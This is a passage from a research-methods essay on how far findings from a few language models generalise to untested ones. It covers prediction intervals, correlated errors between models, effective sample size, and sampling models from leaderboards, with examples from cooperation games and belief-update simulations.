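Larger models might depend less on the random seed. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. The models first became more alike and then diverged. Later in training, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smaller ones never did. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, though, size made little difference. For their main recipe, the correlation between separate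 pretraining runs was 0.78 at 150 million parameters, 0.77 at 300 million and 0.81 at 1 billion. Extrapolating from models of these sizes to a frontier model would be guesswork, so a result from one frontier model is best read as applying only to that particular trained model.

### Predicting an untested model

Researchers who can't retrain a model can still test several existing ones and ask where the next would fall. Suppose that the philanthropist's cooperation rate averages 0.60 across $n$ models, with a standard deviation $s$ of 0.10 between them. A 95% *prediction interval* gives the range in which one more model's rate should lie:

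$$\bar{y} \pm t_{n-1}\, s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is the average, and $t_{n-1}$ is a multiplier that accounts for estimating the standard deviation from only $n$ models. With three models, the multiplier is 4.30 and the margin is 4.30 × 0.10 × 1.155 = 0.50. With twenty models, the multiplier falls to 2.09 and the margin to 0.21.

| Models tested | 95% confidence interval for the class average | 95% prediction interval for a new model |
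|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0.10 to 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.48 to 0.72 | 0.30 to 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.53 to 0.67 | 0.36 to 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.39 to 0.81 |

With three models, the prediction interval extends above 1, the highest possible cooperation rate, so the three results rule out almost nothing about a fourth model. Testing more models keeps narrowing the confidence interval, but the prediction interval can never become much narrower than 0.40 to 0.80, because the models themselves differ by that much. A paper that reports only the confidence interval may make readers overconfident about the model they plan to use.

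The calculation assumes that the models are random draws from the class and that their scores are roughly normal. Researchers usually test models that are popular, cheap or easy to reach, so the first assumption seldom holds. The second fails when the scores are rates close to 0 or 1, and it is then better to work in log-odds and convert the limits back.

Using the range of the observed scores avoids the assumption that scores are normally distributed. If the $n$ tested models and the new one are all random draws from the class, the new one is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so its score falls outside the range of the others with probability $2/(n+1)$. That probability is 50% with three tested models, about 10% with twenty, and 5% with 39.

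Lin advises treating results from fewer than five language models as essentially descriptive and not generalising them beyond the models tested. Multilevel statistical models need about twenty language models for stable estimates of the variance. With few language models, Lin recommends generalising over the test items instead, if they come from a defined population. A study with three language models and 200 randomly generated characters can then provide a good deal of evidence about characters on those three models.

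Often a study only needs to describe the models it tested. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats the models as fixed and the questions as a random sample, which suits someone choosing between six particular models. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) first treated its six models as fixed, then repeated the analysis with the six as a sample from a wider population. It warned that in the second analysis, its estimate of the variance between models was very imprecise. For six random draws from a normal distribution, the true variance could be anywhere from 0.4 to 6 times the estimate.

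The second analysis had random intercepts for the models but no random slopes, so it couldn't show how much an effect would differ in a seventh model.

### Models that make the same mistakes

One could object that this is too cautious. Language models learn from much of the same text by similar methods, so testing one should reveal something about the others. They also often fail in the same way, which would be hard to explain if they were unrelated.

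Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that two models both got wrong. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Pairs from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more, as did pairs of more accurate models, even from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

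Different models also make correlated errors in numerical answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough estimates of unknown quantities and found that errors had a correlation of 0.91 between two answers from the same model and 0.59 between two answers from different models. Changing the model therefore adds some variety, but much less than an unrelated source would.

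The evidence about open-ended writing is less clear. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) examined more than 70 models and found that different models often gave very similar responses to requests with no single right answer. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) extended the work to 13 languages and measured a similarity in meaning of 0.857 between two responses from the same model, compared with 0.750 between responses from two different models.

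However, any two answers to the same request will resemble each other to some extent. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas as a baseline, and 20% to 32% of these pairs passed the original study's threshold for near-identical responses. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity may be real, but the raw scores are inflated.

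### What similarity does to the sample

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what shared mistakes cost. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related on 1,000 items, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Putting the models into the formula for effective sample size gives

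$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.18$$

The nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. At their correlation of 0.391, adding more similar judges could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

Kohli's figure applies to people who want the right answer. For them, a mistake that all the models share is the worst kind, because a vote can't remove it. But a shared mistake is useful to someone predicting what a tenth model will answer, because if nine models make it, a similar tenth model probably will too.

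How much similarity helps therefore depends on whether the new model belongs to the group the researcher sampled. Suppose that cooperation rates vary with a standard deviation of 0.10 between developers' model families and 0.03 between models within a family (invented figures). If a researcher tests nine models from one family, the scores will be close together and will predict the score of a tenth member to within about 0.07.

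For a model from another family, the margin should be about 0.28, because the two families' averages may differ by much more than two members of one family do. A researcher who used the margin of 0.07 would be right only about 40% of the time. The correlation within a family is $0.10^2/(0.10^2 + 0.03^2)$, or 0.92, so for a claim about all families, the nine models count as only $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.92)$, or 1.1 independent ones. A researcher couldn't discover this from the nine scores, since they contain no information about how families differ.

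The same problem arises on a larger scale when generalising from all current models. If twenty of them portray traders as stingy, the next model trained in the usual way probably will too. But they are much weaker evidence about a model trained on very different text, because all twenty were trained on similar text.

### Three models in the same games

Models can share factual errors and still make different choices. In *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation* (2025), Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues had three open models play the same 121 one-round, two-player games, in which each player chose whether to cooperate. The models, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, are nearly the same size. The prompts assigned no personas, so the results concern the models' default players.

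Players always earned 10 points each if both cooperated and 5 each if both defected. If only one defected, the payoffs varied between games, from 5 to 15 points for the defector and from 0 to 10 for the other player.

| Player | Average cooperation | Pattern across the games |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.480 | A mixture of strategies |
| Llama | 0.402 | Close to the human pattern (correlation of 0.89) |
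| Mistral | 0.722 | Cooperated less when defecting against a cooperator paid more than 10 points |
| Qwen | 0.568 | Close to the Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone |

The three models are the same size and played identical games. Their average cooperation rates have a mean of 0.564 and a standard deviation of 0.160. The 95% prediction interval for a fourth model's average runs from −0.23 to 1.36, so it doesn't rule out any possible rate of cooperation.

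The averages also understate the differences between the models, which followed different strategies. A researcher who tested only Llama might have concluded that small language models cooperate much as people do, while one who tested only Qwen might have called them rational players in the game-theoretic sense. Llama's human-like pattern also depended on the method. It appeared only after Cera Palatsi and colleagues guided the model through reasoning steps and used Qwen to filter out illogical answers. When they asked only for a choice, Llama's cooperation looked almost random.

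Some results agree across the three models. Judging from the patterns described, all three cooperated more in games where cooperating always gives the higher payoff than in games where defecting always does. The direction of that difference is more likely to hold for a fourth model than the level of cooperation is.

*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar split in newer models. Six models simulated the same 391 people, who had rated their views on a five-point scale before and after reading online comments. The average error in predicting people's final views ranged from 0.64 points for Gemini 3 Flash to 0.90 for Llama 3.3 70B. But in all six models, the simulated people changed their views more often than the real people did, and by smaller steps.

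A result that holds in all six models tested may still fail in others. If the six were drawn at random, the formula for behaviour that never appears in a sample would put the 95% upper limit on the share of models that are exceptions at 39%.

Pohl and colleagues' results are also evidence against using a model's size to predict its accuracy. Within OpenAI's GPT-5 family, the larger model was more accurate (an average error of 0.73 against 0.82). Across families, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters was more accurate than Llama 3.3 with 70 billion (0.74 against 0.90). A researcher therefore can't use a trend within one family to predict how accurate another developer's model of a given size will be.

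### Drawing a sample of models

Trott asks what would count as a representative sample of language models and finds no clear principles for choosing one. But lists of models exist, unlike lists of characters, and a researcher could draw from one at random. One of the leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used, for example, had over 2,000 entries.

A simple random draw would pick many closely related models, because developers often build several models on one base. Grouping the list by developer and base model first, then drawing one or two models from each group, is better. This may still miss related models whose link isn't public. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no public statement linking the two. Checking the correlations between the chosen models'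 answers would catch such pairs.

The researcher also has to decide whether to weight every model equally or by how much it is used. Equal weighting shows how the listed models behave on average, while weighting by use shows what users encounter, though a few popular models may dominate that average. Either way, the claim should include a date, because the models on the list will change within months.

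A direct test of generalisation is to leave out one model family at a time, predict its results from the other families, and compare the prediction with the actual results. If the predictions fail for some families, the claim should not cover families outside the sample either.

Finally, the prediction interval should be for the quantity in the claim. If the claim is that philanthropists give more than traders, the researcher should calculate the difference between the two for each model, then use those differences to calculate the interval. Suppose the difference averages 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.10 between models. With three models, the interval runs from −0.15 to 0.85, so traders might give more than philanthropists in a fourth model. With twenty models, it runs from 0.14 to 0.56, so the researcher can expect philanthropists to give more in the next model drawn from the same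 list.
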